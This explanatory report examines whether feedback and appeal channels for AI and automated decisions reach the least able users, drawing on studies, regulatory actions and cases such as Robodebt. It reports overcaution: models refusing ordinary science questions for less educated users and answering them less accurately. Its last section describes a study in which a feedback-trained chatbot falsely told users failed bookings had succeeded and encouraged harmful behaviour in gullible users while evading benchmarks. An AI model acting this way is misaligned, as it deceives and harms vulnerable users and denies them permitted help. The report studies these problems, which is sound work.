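AI advice can also remove the doubt that would lead people to check. In an experiment that paid participants for accuracy, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice became less willing to admit they didn't know, even though the advice was wrong. The questions were designed to make the AI fail almost every time, so it is unclear whether advice that is usually right has the same effect. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people who answered medical questions with access to an AI checked facts less often and did worse. In another,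 people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable".

### Which users notice least?

People probably miss more errors on subjects they don't know. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) interviewed people who mostly thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar topics. One described a weaker cue, saying that an answer sometimes just seemed oddly phrased. These are self-assessments, and they can't account for errors the interviewees never noticed. Still, if the interviewees are right, users are least able to check ChatGPT's answers on the subjects where they most need its help.

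The evidence on other differences between users is thin. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy thinking hard, resisted persuasion best. This is the nearest thing to a comparison between able and less able users, but enjoying hard thinking is not the same as being educated or skilled. Their first experiment used undergraduates with an average age of about 22, so we can't infer much from it about pensioners or people who left school early. Bean and colleagues did recruit a cross-section of British adults and asked about their education, English fluency and experience with LLMs, but they used the answers to check for confounding, and their main results are for all participants together. Participants also had to speak English.

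Older people may be less able to spot AI errors because they have less experience with AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 47 of 56 younger participants had used an LLM before, compared with 9 of 74 older ones, yet the two groups trusted AI about equally. Someone who has never used a chatbot has had no chance to see one fail, so equal trust could leave older users more exposed to errors. But the older participants were more confident in their own judgements, which might protect them. The experiment was about moral dilemmas and didn't test whether anyone noticed a factual error.

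Researchers have more often varied the AI's answers than compared different kinds of users. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier experiments, several of which added explanations, sources or disclaimers to wrong answers and measured whether people still accepted them. None of the studies described here showed the same AI errors to people who differ in education, age, disability or language and compared how many in each group noticed. An operator therefore has no published detection rates that it could apply directly to its least able users.

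### Do the same users get worse answers?

Users who are bad at noticing errors would be especially disadvantaged if the system also gave them more errors. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found this in some of the leading models of the time. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user, and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The table shows the share of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly when the biographies differed only in education and country.

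| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Of the three models, only GPT-4 was about equally accurate for everyone. Claude Opus did only slightly worse for an educated Iranian or a less educated American, but its accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for a less educated Iranian. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so the user's education can't explain most of its decline. The wording of the biographies also mattered, since Claude Opus scored about 80% with another pair of biographies of less educated Iranians.

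Across these questions and a second set about common misconceptions, Claude Opus also refused to answer a less educated foreign user 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. When one such user asked a science question whose answer was "nuclear" bombs, Claude declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Users can see that they were refused, but they may not realise that the refusal is an error, because they don't know that the same model answers the same question for other people.

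If the table's figures for Claude Opus applied to real users, the less educated Iranian user would fail to get a correct answer about seven times as often as a user who gave no biography (30.7% against 4.4%). This gap might not show up in the number of reports if the Iranian user also noticed fewer of the failures.

There are good reasons not to apply the figures so directly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may exaggerate the effect. In one, Alexei writes in broken English about fishing and old cars in his Russian village, and few people open a conversation about science this way. But a chatbot can still learn about its user from spelling and grammar, or from memory of earlier conversations, which is why the researchers worried about ChatGPT's memory feature. Bean and colleagues give another reason for caution about artificial users. When they replaced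 their participants with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their scores for identifying conditions did not predict at all which scenarios real people would find hard.

Tests on newer models give mixed results. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested three Claude models and found them less accurate for users with a basic reading level than for advanced readers. The Sonnet models in particular often gave the basic readers wrong answers or sent them to simpler material. But accuracy on two of the question sets also fell for sceptical users, who are probably quite good at noticing errors.

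*Check My Work?* (2025) suggests how less knowledgeable users could get worse answers without revealing anything about their background. It tested models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families on questions from a simulated student. A model's accuracy rose by up to 14.7% when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15% when the student mentioned a wrong one. Both extremes came from the smallest model, and the effects were generally much weaker in the full-sized ones. A student who has misunderstood the material is therefore more likely to have the misunderstanding confirmed, and is also the least likely to notice. If operators put their smaller and cheaper models in free products, people who can't afford to pay would be the most exposed.

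The language of the question mattered little in a more recent test. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better in Persian, and the largest gap in favour of English was 2.5 percentage points, for Grok 4. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a moderate English advantage for Grok 4. Individual answers often changed with the language, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This is reassuring for people who can write a clear question in Persian, but the test didn't cover people who have to ask in poor English or who leave out many of the relevant facts in any language.

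There is therefore good evidence that some models from 2024 give worse answers to the least able users. The evidence is less clear for 2025 models, and these studies didn't test the newest ones. None of the tests measured the accuracy of answers given to real users with different levels of education.

### Finding the feedback button

A user who notices an error has to find somewhere to report it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied this step with the online marketplace eBay in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They first inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback, which left 32, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. They then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to each rate three of 12 selected products. Finally, they interviewed 13 eBay users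 as they tried a prototype feedback tool.

Many of the products hid the button. In some, it appeared only when the user hovered over the answer with a mouse or kept a finger pressed on it. Others put it in a menu or far from the answer. A few let people give feedback on the website but not in the mobile version. In the interviews, everybody noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons directly below the AI's output, but some people missed them when they lay on top of an image, where they blended in. A bold text label made them easier to find.

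Users who found the form then had to understand its categories. The products offered labels such as "Being lazy", "overactive refusal" and "text rendering", which make sense to the people who build the model but may not to others. The eBay employees struggled to distinguish "irrelevant" answers from "inaccurate" ones. In the prototype, "unsafe" made participants think mainly of physical danger, although the category was also meant for things like harassment. Participants also doubted that they or other users could tell whether something was a legal, copyright or privacy violation. Frik and colleagues suggest the label "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", so that people don't feel they have to be sure.

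The 13 participants were fairly well placed to use such a tool. All were between 36 and 70, lived in the United States and were fluent in English, and over half had used eBay for more than 15 years. Frik and colleagues don't report whether anyone had a disability. They showed each participant a scenario in which something had gone wrong, so nobody had to detect an error before reporting it.

The study therefore shows that the obstacles exist, but not how many people each one stops or who those people are. The obstacles are probably no smaller for the users it left out. Someone with a tremor may struggle to hold a finger on an answer, and someone with poor sight may not see a link whose colour is too faint to meet accessibility guidelines, as it was in some of the products. A reader who is still learning English will probably find "overactive refusal" harder to understand than a fluent reader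 would. But these are inferences. Frik and colleagues say there is little research on how users experience AI feedback tools, and neither their study nor any other study of AI products described here compared filing rates between groups.

### Reporting something serious

The thumbs-down button works less well for serious errors than for minor ones. Participants readily used it when their scenario involved an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When the scenario seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some didn't use the thumbs buttons at first, especially if they saw them as a simple vote. Instead, they looked in menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself.

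Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and adding a separate "Report a problem" option, ideally with a link to customer support. But a second option could easily confuse users. Some existing products list "Send Feedback" and "Report Violation" next to each other, and when the researchers put a flag beside the thumbs, some participants couldn't tell what it was for. Reporting a legal problem also usually took more steps and more reading than complaining about a dull answer. Some forms had no category for harm or bias, or hid it below the top level, so users might not have known that the company wanted to hear about those problems.

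A vote may also not help the person who casts it. The operator might use it to train the model, but most of the products had no information about what would happen to feedback, and some participants doubted that anybody would read it or fix the problem. Frik and colleagues advise companies to thank users but make clear that an individual reply is unlikely. That is reasonable when the error is a clumsy product description. But if the error has cost the user money, a thumbs-down counts towards the filing rate even though it has almost no chance of leading to a correction.

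Specialist reporting forms are meant for more serious flaws, but they require more knowledge to use. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that many AI researchers didn't know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, or didn't know which one applied to their flaw. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Only 3 of the 12 systems in the survey let people report anonymously. This could deter people who depend on the operator and fear reprisals, such as some hospital patients.

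Simplifying the form solves only part of the problem, because a developer may need details to reproduce a flaw, such as the version of the model, whether the person used it through a website or another company's product, and where they were. A security researcher can supply these, but a tenant whose landlord's chatbot misstated the notice period probably doesn't know which model it used. Longpre and colleagues tried to reduce the burden by building a form that requires only six fields and shows others only when earlier answers make them relevant. They tested it with security researchers and other professional flaw-finders, who reported real flaws they had already identified, so we don't know how well it would work for the tenant.

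Regulators have started to treat a difficult reporting process as a possible breach of the law. Their most detailed findings concern Facebook and Instagram, which are social networks rather than AI assistants, but the obstacles are similar. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer an easy way to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. In October 2025 the European Commission announced that Meta, which owns both networks, appeared to be breaching both requirements (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). According to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*, the Commission objected to unnecessary steps and to "dark patterns", deceptive designs that can confuse or deter users.

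Facebook and Instagram users had to click 11 to 20 times to reach the tool for reporting illegal content, and prompts urged them to consult a lawyer first, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). People who appealed against a moderation decision couldn't explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. Meta has now promised to put the reporting tool within two clicks, fill in the user's name and the web address automatically, and replace the legal explanation with a choice of common categories such as fraud. It will also remove the emotionally manipulative wording. People who appeal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files.

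Several of these changes should especially help the least able users. A person who can't explain which law a post breaks can still choose "fraud" from a list. Advice to see a lawyer probably deters people who can't afford one more than people who can.

The European Commission made Meta's promises legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*). Three days later, it raised a new complaint about scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta had failed to provide adequate tools for reporting these advertisements, even when users had recognised them as scams. These users had spotted the problem, which is the harder step for many people who meet AI errors, but still lacked a good way to report it.

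In April 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* also concluded provisionally that Meta was not doing enough to keep children under 13 off its networks. The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures* adds that it took up to seven clicks to reach the tool for reporting an underage user, and that reports frequently led to no action. The finding covers whether Meta removes young children once somebody reports them. It doesn't show how often children themselves report harm, which an operator would need to know to estimate their filing rate.

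Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make its changes, so it is too early to know whether the two-click route will bring in reports from people who used to give up, or mainly more reports from people who would have managed 20 clicks.

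## Who appeals automated decisions?

Hardly anybody appeals an unfavourable decision, even though people are usually told when one has been made. A patient gets a letter refusing her insurance claim, and a homeowner gets a new valuation of his house in the post. They may not know whether the decision is wrong, but they know there is a decision to question, which gives them an advantage over people who receive a wrong answer from a chatbot.

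### Denied health-insurance claims

The largest set of figures covers plans on HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for people who buy their own health insurance. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers denied about 85 million claims for in-network care (from providers under contract with the insurer) in 2024, or 19% of those they received. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%. KFF calculates that insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of appeals. Customers who lose can sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer, and at least 5,881 appeals went to one.

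Many of the denials behind the 0.3% were correct or did no harm, so the figure doesn't measure how often people with a reason to appeal did so. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. If a doctor's office sent in a new claim and the insurer paid it, the original still counted as denied. An earlier KFF survey gives a closer measure because it starts with people who had noticed a problem. Among insured adults who reported trouble with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had made a formal appeal.

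Many people don't know that they can appeal to anyone other than the insurer. In the same survey, 40% believed they had a legal right to go to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Awareness was lowest (34%) among people with the plans described here. It was higher (45%) among people with Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, so the poorest patients were not the least informed.

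The government collects the appeal figures as totals from each insurer, so they can't show whether poorer patients appeal less often than richer ones or whether appeal rates differ by race. The figures also don't separate the denials that a computer issued from those that a person decided.

### What an overturn rate leaves out

The appeals provide almost no information about the 99.7% of denials that weren't appealed, so the 66% isn't evidence that most of an insurer's denials are right or that a third of them are wrong.

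Suppose that people appeal 1% of denials and reviewers overturn 40% of those. Out of 10,000 denials, reviewers look at 100 and overturn 40. Nobody looks at the other 9,900. If all of these are correct, there are 40 errors in total and the error rate is 0.4%. If all of them are wrong, there are 9,940 errors and the rate is 99.4%. In general:

error rate = a × o + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of decisions that people appeal, o is the overturn rate, and u is the error rate among decisions that nobody appeals. When a is 1%, u counts 99 times as much as o. The appeals data contain no information about u, so with KFF's figures, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 99.8%.

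Guessing who appeals is not a reliable way to narrow the range. If people mostly appeal when they have a strong case, u should be lower than o. If the people with the strongest cases tend to be too ill or too poor to pursue them, u could be higher. Both effects could exist in the same system, with the first dominating among able users and the second among the least able. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed decisions would be much more useful. If careful reviewers found 60 errors in a sample of 400, the overall error rate in the example would be about 15%, give or take 3.5 percentage points.

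Even the lower limit assumes that the reviewers are right. An insurer that upholds its own decision has not shown that the decision was correct. Conversely, a reviewer may overturn a denial because the patient has sent a document that wasn't in the original claim, in which case the system may have decided correctly on the information it had.

### Property-tax appeals in Cook County

Researchers can use property-tax records to compare people who appeal with neighbours who don't. Local governments in the United States tax homes according to an assessed value, which large jurisdictions usually calculate with automated models because they have too many homes to inspect. In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2021) matched appeals from 2002 to 2015 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, to mortgage records that state the homeowner's race. They compared homeowners in the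 same year and the same census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people.

| Stage | County average | Black homeowners compared with white neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal in a given year | 14.6% | 1.1 percentage points lower |
| Win, among those who appeal | 67.4% | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Size of reduction, among those who win | 12.0% | 0.48 percentage points smaller |

These gaps are modest, but they all favour white homeowners, so they compound. If white homeowners had the county's average rates, 9.8% of them would win a reduction each year, compared with 8.8% of their Black neighbours. Averaged over all homeowners, including those who didn't appeal, the reduction would be 1.18% for white homeowners and 1.02% for Black homeowners. That difference of 0.16 percentage points is close to the 0.2 points a year that Avenancio-León and Howard measured directly.

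Black homeowners appealed less even though their assessments were about 5% higher, relative to market price, than those of white neighbours. Appeals probably helped to create this difference. By a rough calculation, their yearly effect would add up to about half of the gap over the 14 years or so that a typical owner stays. The calculation ignores how the result of one appeal might affect a homeowner's decision to appeal again.

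Avenancio-León and Howard suggest that distrust of public institutions is one reason some homeowners don't appeal. They had no data on education or native language, so they couldn't test whether these also mattered. Deliberate discrimination by assessors is possible but hard to reconcile with how they work, since they value thousands of homes by computer and seldom know who owns them.

Comparing close neighbours also leaves out differences between neighbourhoods, which can be large. The Cook County Treasurer's Office describes a census tract where more than 60% of homeowners appealed their 2021 reassessments, and where tax bills rose by 14.4%. In a tract in Chicago's Gage Park neighbourhood, bills rose by about 22.9%.

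An appeal can also hurt people who don't make one. When a county needs to raise a fixed amount, any reduction for one property owner means a higher bill for the others. The Cook County Treasurer's Office found that nearly $2 billion in taxes shifted from businesses to homeowners over three years, largely because commercial owners successfully contested their valuations. Most AI appeals don't work like this, since correcting one person's credit file doesn't harm other borrowers. But when a system allocates a limited number of subsidised flats, an applicant who wins an appeal may move ahead of somebody with an equally good case who didn't appeal.

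Avenancio-León and Howard also cite a 2013 study by McMillen, which found that appeals in Cook County made assessments more uniform overall but made the property tax more regressive, meaning that it fell more heavily on cheaper homes. This was largely because few of the most over-assessed owners appealed. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have approved of the appeals process, even though it failed many of the people most harmed by the original errors.

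### Robodebt

In Australia, some people won their appeals against an automated system, but the government kept using it. From 2015 to 2019, the Robodebt scheme demanded that people repay welfare benefits because they had supposedly earned more than they declared. The University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), an interview with the law professor Terry Carney, explains the error. The scheme took a person's earnings over six or 12 months from tax records and divided them evenly between the fortnights. But a person's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight, and the department's own data showed that only 7% of clients had stable earnings.

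Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed, and the government bills her for money she doesn't owe.

Carney counts 794,000 false and unlawful debts, worth A$1.751 billion, against about 526,000 people. An earlier inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, gives a similar total but counts about 433,000 people. It adds that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

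The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could overturn debts but dealt with only about five in every 10,000. Some recipients couldn't respond to the first letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exclude certain vulnerable people or give them extra help, but it marked their files inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed.

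The few people who reached the tribunal gave the warning that a fire alarm is meant to give. In March 2017 Carney, then a tribunal member, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission, which is a formal public inquiry, later found 424 cases in which the tribunal had ruled that averaging was the wrong way to calculate all or part of a debt, according to a minister quoted in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney puts the number of rulings at 220.

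The government neither changed its policy nor appealed against these rulings. The tribunal's first level sat in private, and an appeal to the second level would have made its decisions public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Carney adds that the government didn't tell all the tribunal's members about the earlier rulings, so the next person to appeal might have had to win the same argument from the beginning.

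It took two test cases in the Federal Court to end the scheme. In the first, the government cancelled the debt shortly before the hearing, which left the court nothing to decide. It also cancelled the debt in the second, *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, but refused to pay interest on money it had already taken, so the case continued. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce every debt based on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

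The first test case shows why success rates can mislead. The claimant got her debt cancelled, which a channel would record as a success, but the government used the cancellation to avoid a ruling that would have helped everyone else. An operator that quietly gives in to everyone who complains could report a 100% success rate while leaving the underlying fault in place for years.

### Michigan's MiDAS

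MiDAS, a computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency, checked benefit claims for discrepancies. From October 2013 until August 2015, the agency let it issue findings of fraud without a human decision. People accused of fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

The right to appeal was of little use to people who didn't know they had been accused. The agency sent questions to online accounts that many claimants had stopped checking once they found work, and it could find against them if they didn't answer. Some learned what had happened only when the state seized their tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

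In 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that year. It later re-examined 22,427 of them and concluded that about 93% were wrong. A wider review brought the number of people falsely accused to about 40,000. The agency checked findings whether or not anyone had appealed, so it could find errors that an overturn rate leaves out.

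### Appealing with somebody's help

People who would struggle to appeal alone may manage it with help. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed people about this in two places in 2023 for *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024). Near Chennai in southern India, they interviewed 20 applicants for free land deeds and nine other people, who were officials or worked for a non-governmental organisation (NGO). The applicants belonged to Irula communities, an Indigenous group that India recognises as historically marginalised. Around Boston, they interviewed six people who had applied for housing assistance, along with two case managers, three lawyers and four housing officials. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions, but governments are developing them for similar services.

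Near Chennai, applicants first had to prove they had applied. Officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application, so the NGO's coordinators told families to keep copies and asked officials to sign and date them at each follow-up. If an official still didn't respond, the coordinators could file a freedom-of-information request to find out where the application was. Applicants also had reason to fear the people they were complaining about. Residents of one village said a local leader had pushed them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election.

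In the Boston area, the main dangers were deadlines and legal language. Applicants generally had ten days to respond to a letter from the housing authority. One woman had checked on her application regularly for about a decade before discovering that she was no longer on the waiting list, and staff told her to reapply. A tenant facing the loss of housing assistance might go to a hearing, apologise and promise it won't happen again. A lawyer for that tenant would bring evidence of treatment for anxiety and depression and explain how a change in medication would prevent further trouble. The lawyer would also know to ask for a "reasonable accommodation", the legal term for an adjustment for a disability. Officials aren't supposed to insist on the phrase, but one lawyer said people who don't use it may not get the help they are entitled to.

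One of the applicants, an immigrant from El Salvador, appealed successfully with a case manager's help. Afterwards she still didn't understand why the authority had refused her, and she said she wouldn't appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody. Her case suggests that a clear explanation matters less than having somebody who can act on it. It also shows how a successful appeal can make a channel look more accessible than it is, since she probably wouldn't have appealed on her own.

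We can't estimate from this study how often people without help give up, because Karusala and colleagues found most of their applicants through the NGO, lawyers and case managers. People without help were therefore the least likely to take part. There may be many of them, since legal services near Boston were scarce and most focused on keeping people in their homes. Fewer were available to challenge a refused application.

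An operator that wants to reach the least able users should therefore make its channel work for their helpers too. If it accepts appeals only through the account holder's own login, a case manager can't file one. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed an interface to help social counsellors understand and contest the decisions of a welfare fraud detection system.

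### Rights that begin with a request

Colorado has moved from regulating AI systems in advance towards giving individuals rights after a decision. Its 2024 AI act, which never took effect, would have required developers and operators of high-risk systems to manage risks and assess their systems' impact. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops most of these duties but still requires developers to document their systems' limitations for operators. For the people affected, the new act mainly offers notice, correction of data and human review, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains.

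The act covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. An operator must tell people that it uses the technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the operator has 30 days to send them a plain-language explanation that includes the technology's role. The person may then ask to see the personal data involved, have factual mistakes corrected and have a human reconsider the decision.

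According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the computer. But the operator has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and doesn't have to correct a score or a prediction. An applicant whose file is accurate but whose score is absurd can therefore ask only for the review.

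The notices should help with detection, since they must be accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English, and the operator must send the explanation without being asked. The person then has to act. Under an October 2026 draft of the detailed rules, an operator that doesn't hold the relevant data must send the person a list of every third party that does, with instructions for contacting each. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that operators can't trace all these companies within the 15 days allowed. Using the list would also be a lot of work for the applicant, who might have to write to several data brokers to correct one debt.

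If the operator ignores a request, the applicant can't sue under the act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the office must usually give the operator 60 days to fix the problem first. Most of the requirements probably won't apply to health insurers, because the act largely exempts organisations that federal health-privacy law covers. As of late November 2026, the act was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as new rules in California (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

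Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest automated decisions. The later AI Act adds a right to an explanation and a right to complain to a regulator.

| Law | What people can ask for | Decisions covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | 25 May 2018 |
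| EU AI Act, Article 85 | A regulator's attention to a complaint | Any suspected breach of the act | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Significant decisions based on most listed types of high-risk system | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable |
| California's rules | Either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, with exceptions | Significant decisions without human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
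| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Correction of data and human review | Consequential decisions that the technology materially influences | 1 January 2027 |

Unlike Article 22, Colorado's act applies even when a human makes the final choice. The European Court of Justice narrowed this difference in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

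In the same ruling, the court treated Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so it protects people who never complain. An operator may make solely automated decisions only if it needs them for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. But when one of these exceptions applies, the remaining safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision, mostly depend on the person using them.

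The AI Act also combines both approaches. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and check the quality of their data, and it gives individuals a right to an explanation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for the listed systems until as late as December 2027. Article 85 unusually allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to complain, so an advocacy group can act without finding a victim willing to come forward. But a complaint to a regulator doesn't entitle the victim to a new decision.

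Even a perfect review helps only the people who request one. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 500 able applicants and 500 of the least able. If 30% of the first group and 3% of the second request a review, and the reviewers catch every mistake, they will correct 150 errors in the first group and 15 in the second. If the lender instead finds and repairs a fault behind 40% of the errors before it launches the model, it spares 200 people in each group, and none of them needs to request a review. Colorado's 2024 act was meant to encourage such repairs, but it never took effect, so nobody knows how many errors its assessments would have caught.

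## What do developers miss when they learn from the reports they receive?

One user's report can sometimes lead to a fix for everyone. When users of Claude Code reported that it had become forgetful, Anthropic fixed the fault for all users, including those who had never noticed it. Other errors affect a single case. If a benefits office mistypes a woman's income, her appeal may correct her file, but it won't help a man whose income the office also mistyped.

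The correction rate is a suitable measure for individual mistakes like these, because each victim has to contest their own. When the same fault affects many people, it matters more whether anyone reports it.

### When one report is enough

Suppose that a fault affects n people and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability p of reporting it. As with Boxer and colleagues' cold buildings, the chance of at least one report is:

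1 − (1 − p)^n

If each affected person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a fault, a fault that affects 500 people has a 99% chance of being reported at least once, while one that affects 20 people has an 18% chance.

Average-case evaluation is easiest to defend for shared faults, because able users can report them on everyone's behalf. In the worked example at the start, an able user had a 30% chance of noticing an error and reporting it (0.6 × 0.5), and one of the least able users had a 2% chance (0.2 × 0.1). If a fault affects ten people from each group, there is a 98% chance that somebody reports it, almost entirely because of the able users. For such faults, making reporting easier for able users may also be the most an operator can do for the least able.

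Learning from reports stops working when a fault affects only people who seldom report. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives the wrong deadline only in its Tamil version, and all 20 people who rely on the answer are among the least able users. The chance that anyone reports it is 33%. If one able user also sees the wrong deadline, the chance rises to 53%. The fault would have to affect 149 of the least able users for the chance of a report to reach 95%, compared with 9 able users.

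The formula may still overestimate the chance that someone reports the fault, since the 20 people could all be silent for the same reason, such as a reporting form that exists only in English. It also assumes that the operator acts on a single report, but Australia's government kept Robodebt going after hundreds of rulings against it. A busy operator might reasonably wait for five similar reports before investigating. The fault that affects 500 people would then have only a 56% chance of being investigated, and the one that affects 20 would have almost none.

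### Training on users' approval

Developers also use feedback in bulk, to estimate how good a model is or to train the next one. The estimates can be very inaccurate because few people leave feedback, and those who do are often annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system that appeared to give good answers 34% of the time when the true figure was 83%. The paper builds on post-stratification, which estimates quality within each group and then averages the groups, weighted by their true sizes. This prevents groups that respond often from dominating the result, but the estimate for a group that rarely responds still depends on the few members who do.

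Training on feedback can do more damage if some users approve of answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), because giving real people harmful advice would have raised ethical problems. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In most experiments, another copy of the same model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.

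Each round of training began with a new batch of conversations. Williams and colleagues treated the top-rated sixteenth as if users had given those conversations a thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs down. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely. The retrained chatbot produced the conversations for the next round.

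At first, all the users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. It learned to do so within a few rounds. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error message. Acting as a therapist, it praised a pharmacist with a gambling problem for her "clever" plan to sell medicine from the pharmacy.

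Most real people would probably not approve of a therapist encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest properly. This earned it the highest score, because encouraging everybody would have lost it the approval of the 98%, and being careful with everybody would have lost it the approval of the 2%.

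The chatbot learned to target gullible users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, gameable users were marked only by having red as their favourite colour instead of blue, and the chatbot learned to target them even faster. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it had to work out who was gameable during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. An operator therefore can't solve the problem just by hiding users' vulnerabilities from the model.

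These gameable users are also among the least able, but unlike people who stay silent, they find and use the feedback buttons. Because they haven't noticed the error, they give positive feedback, and the developer counts the harm as a success.

### Why the average looked fine

If 2% of users are gameable and a chatbot harms all of them but nobody else, 98% of its conversations are fine. A developer could easily mistake the rest for noise.

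Standard tests may miss the problem because they seldom contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on the chatbot after training it with 2% gameable users, and its scores were no different from the original model's. Breaking user ratings down by group wouldn't have helped either, because the gameable users were satisfied. Even a training objective designed to protect the worst-off group wouldn't protect these users if it used ratings to identify that group.

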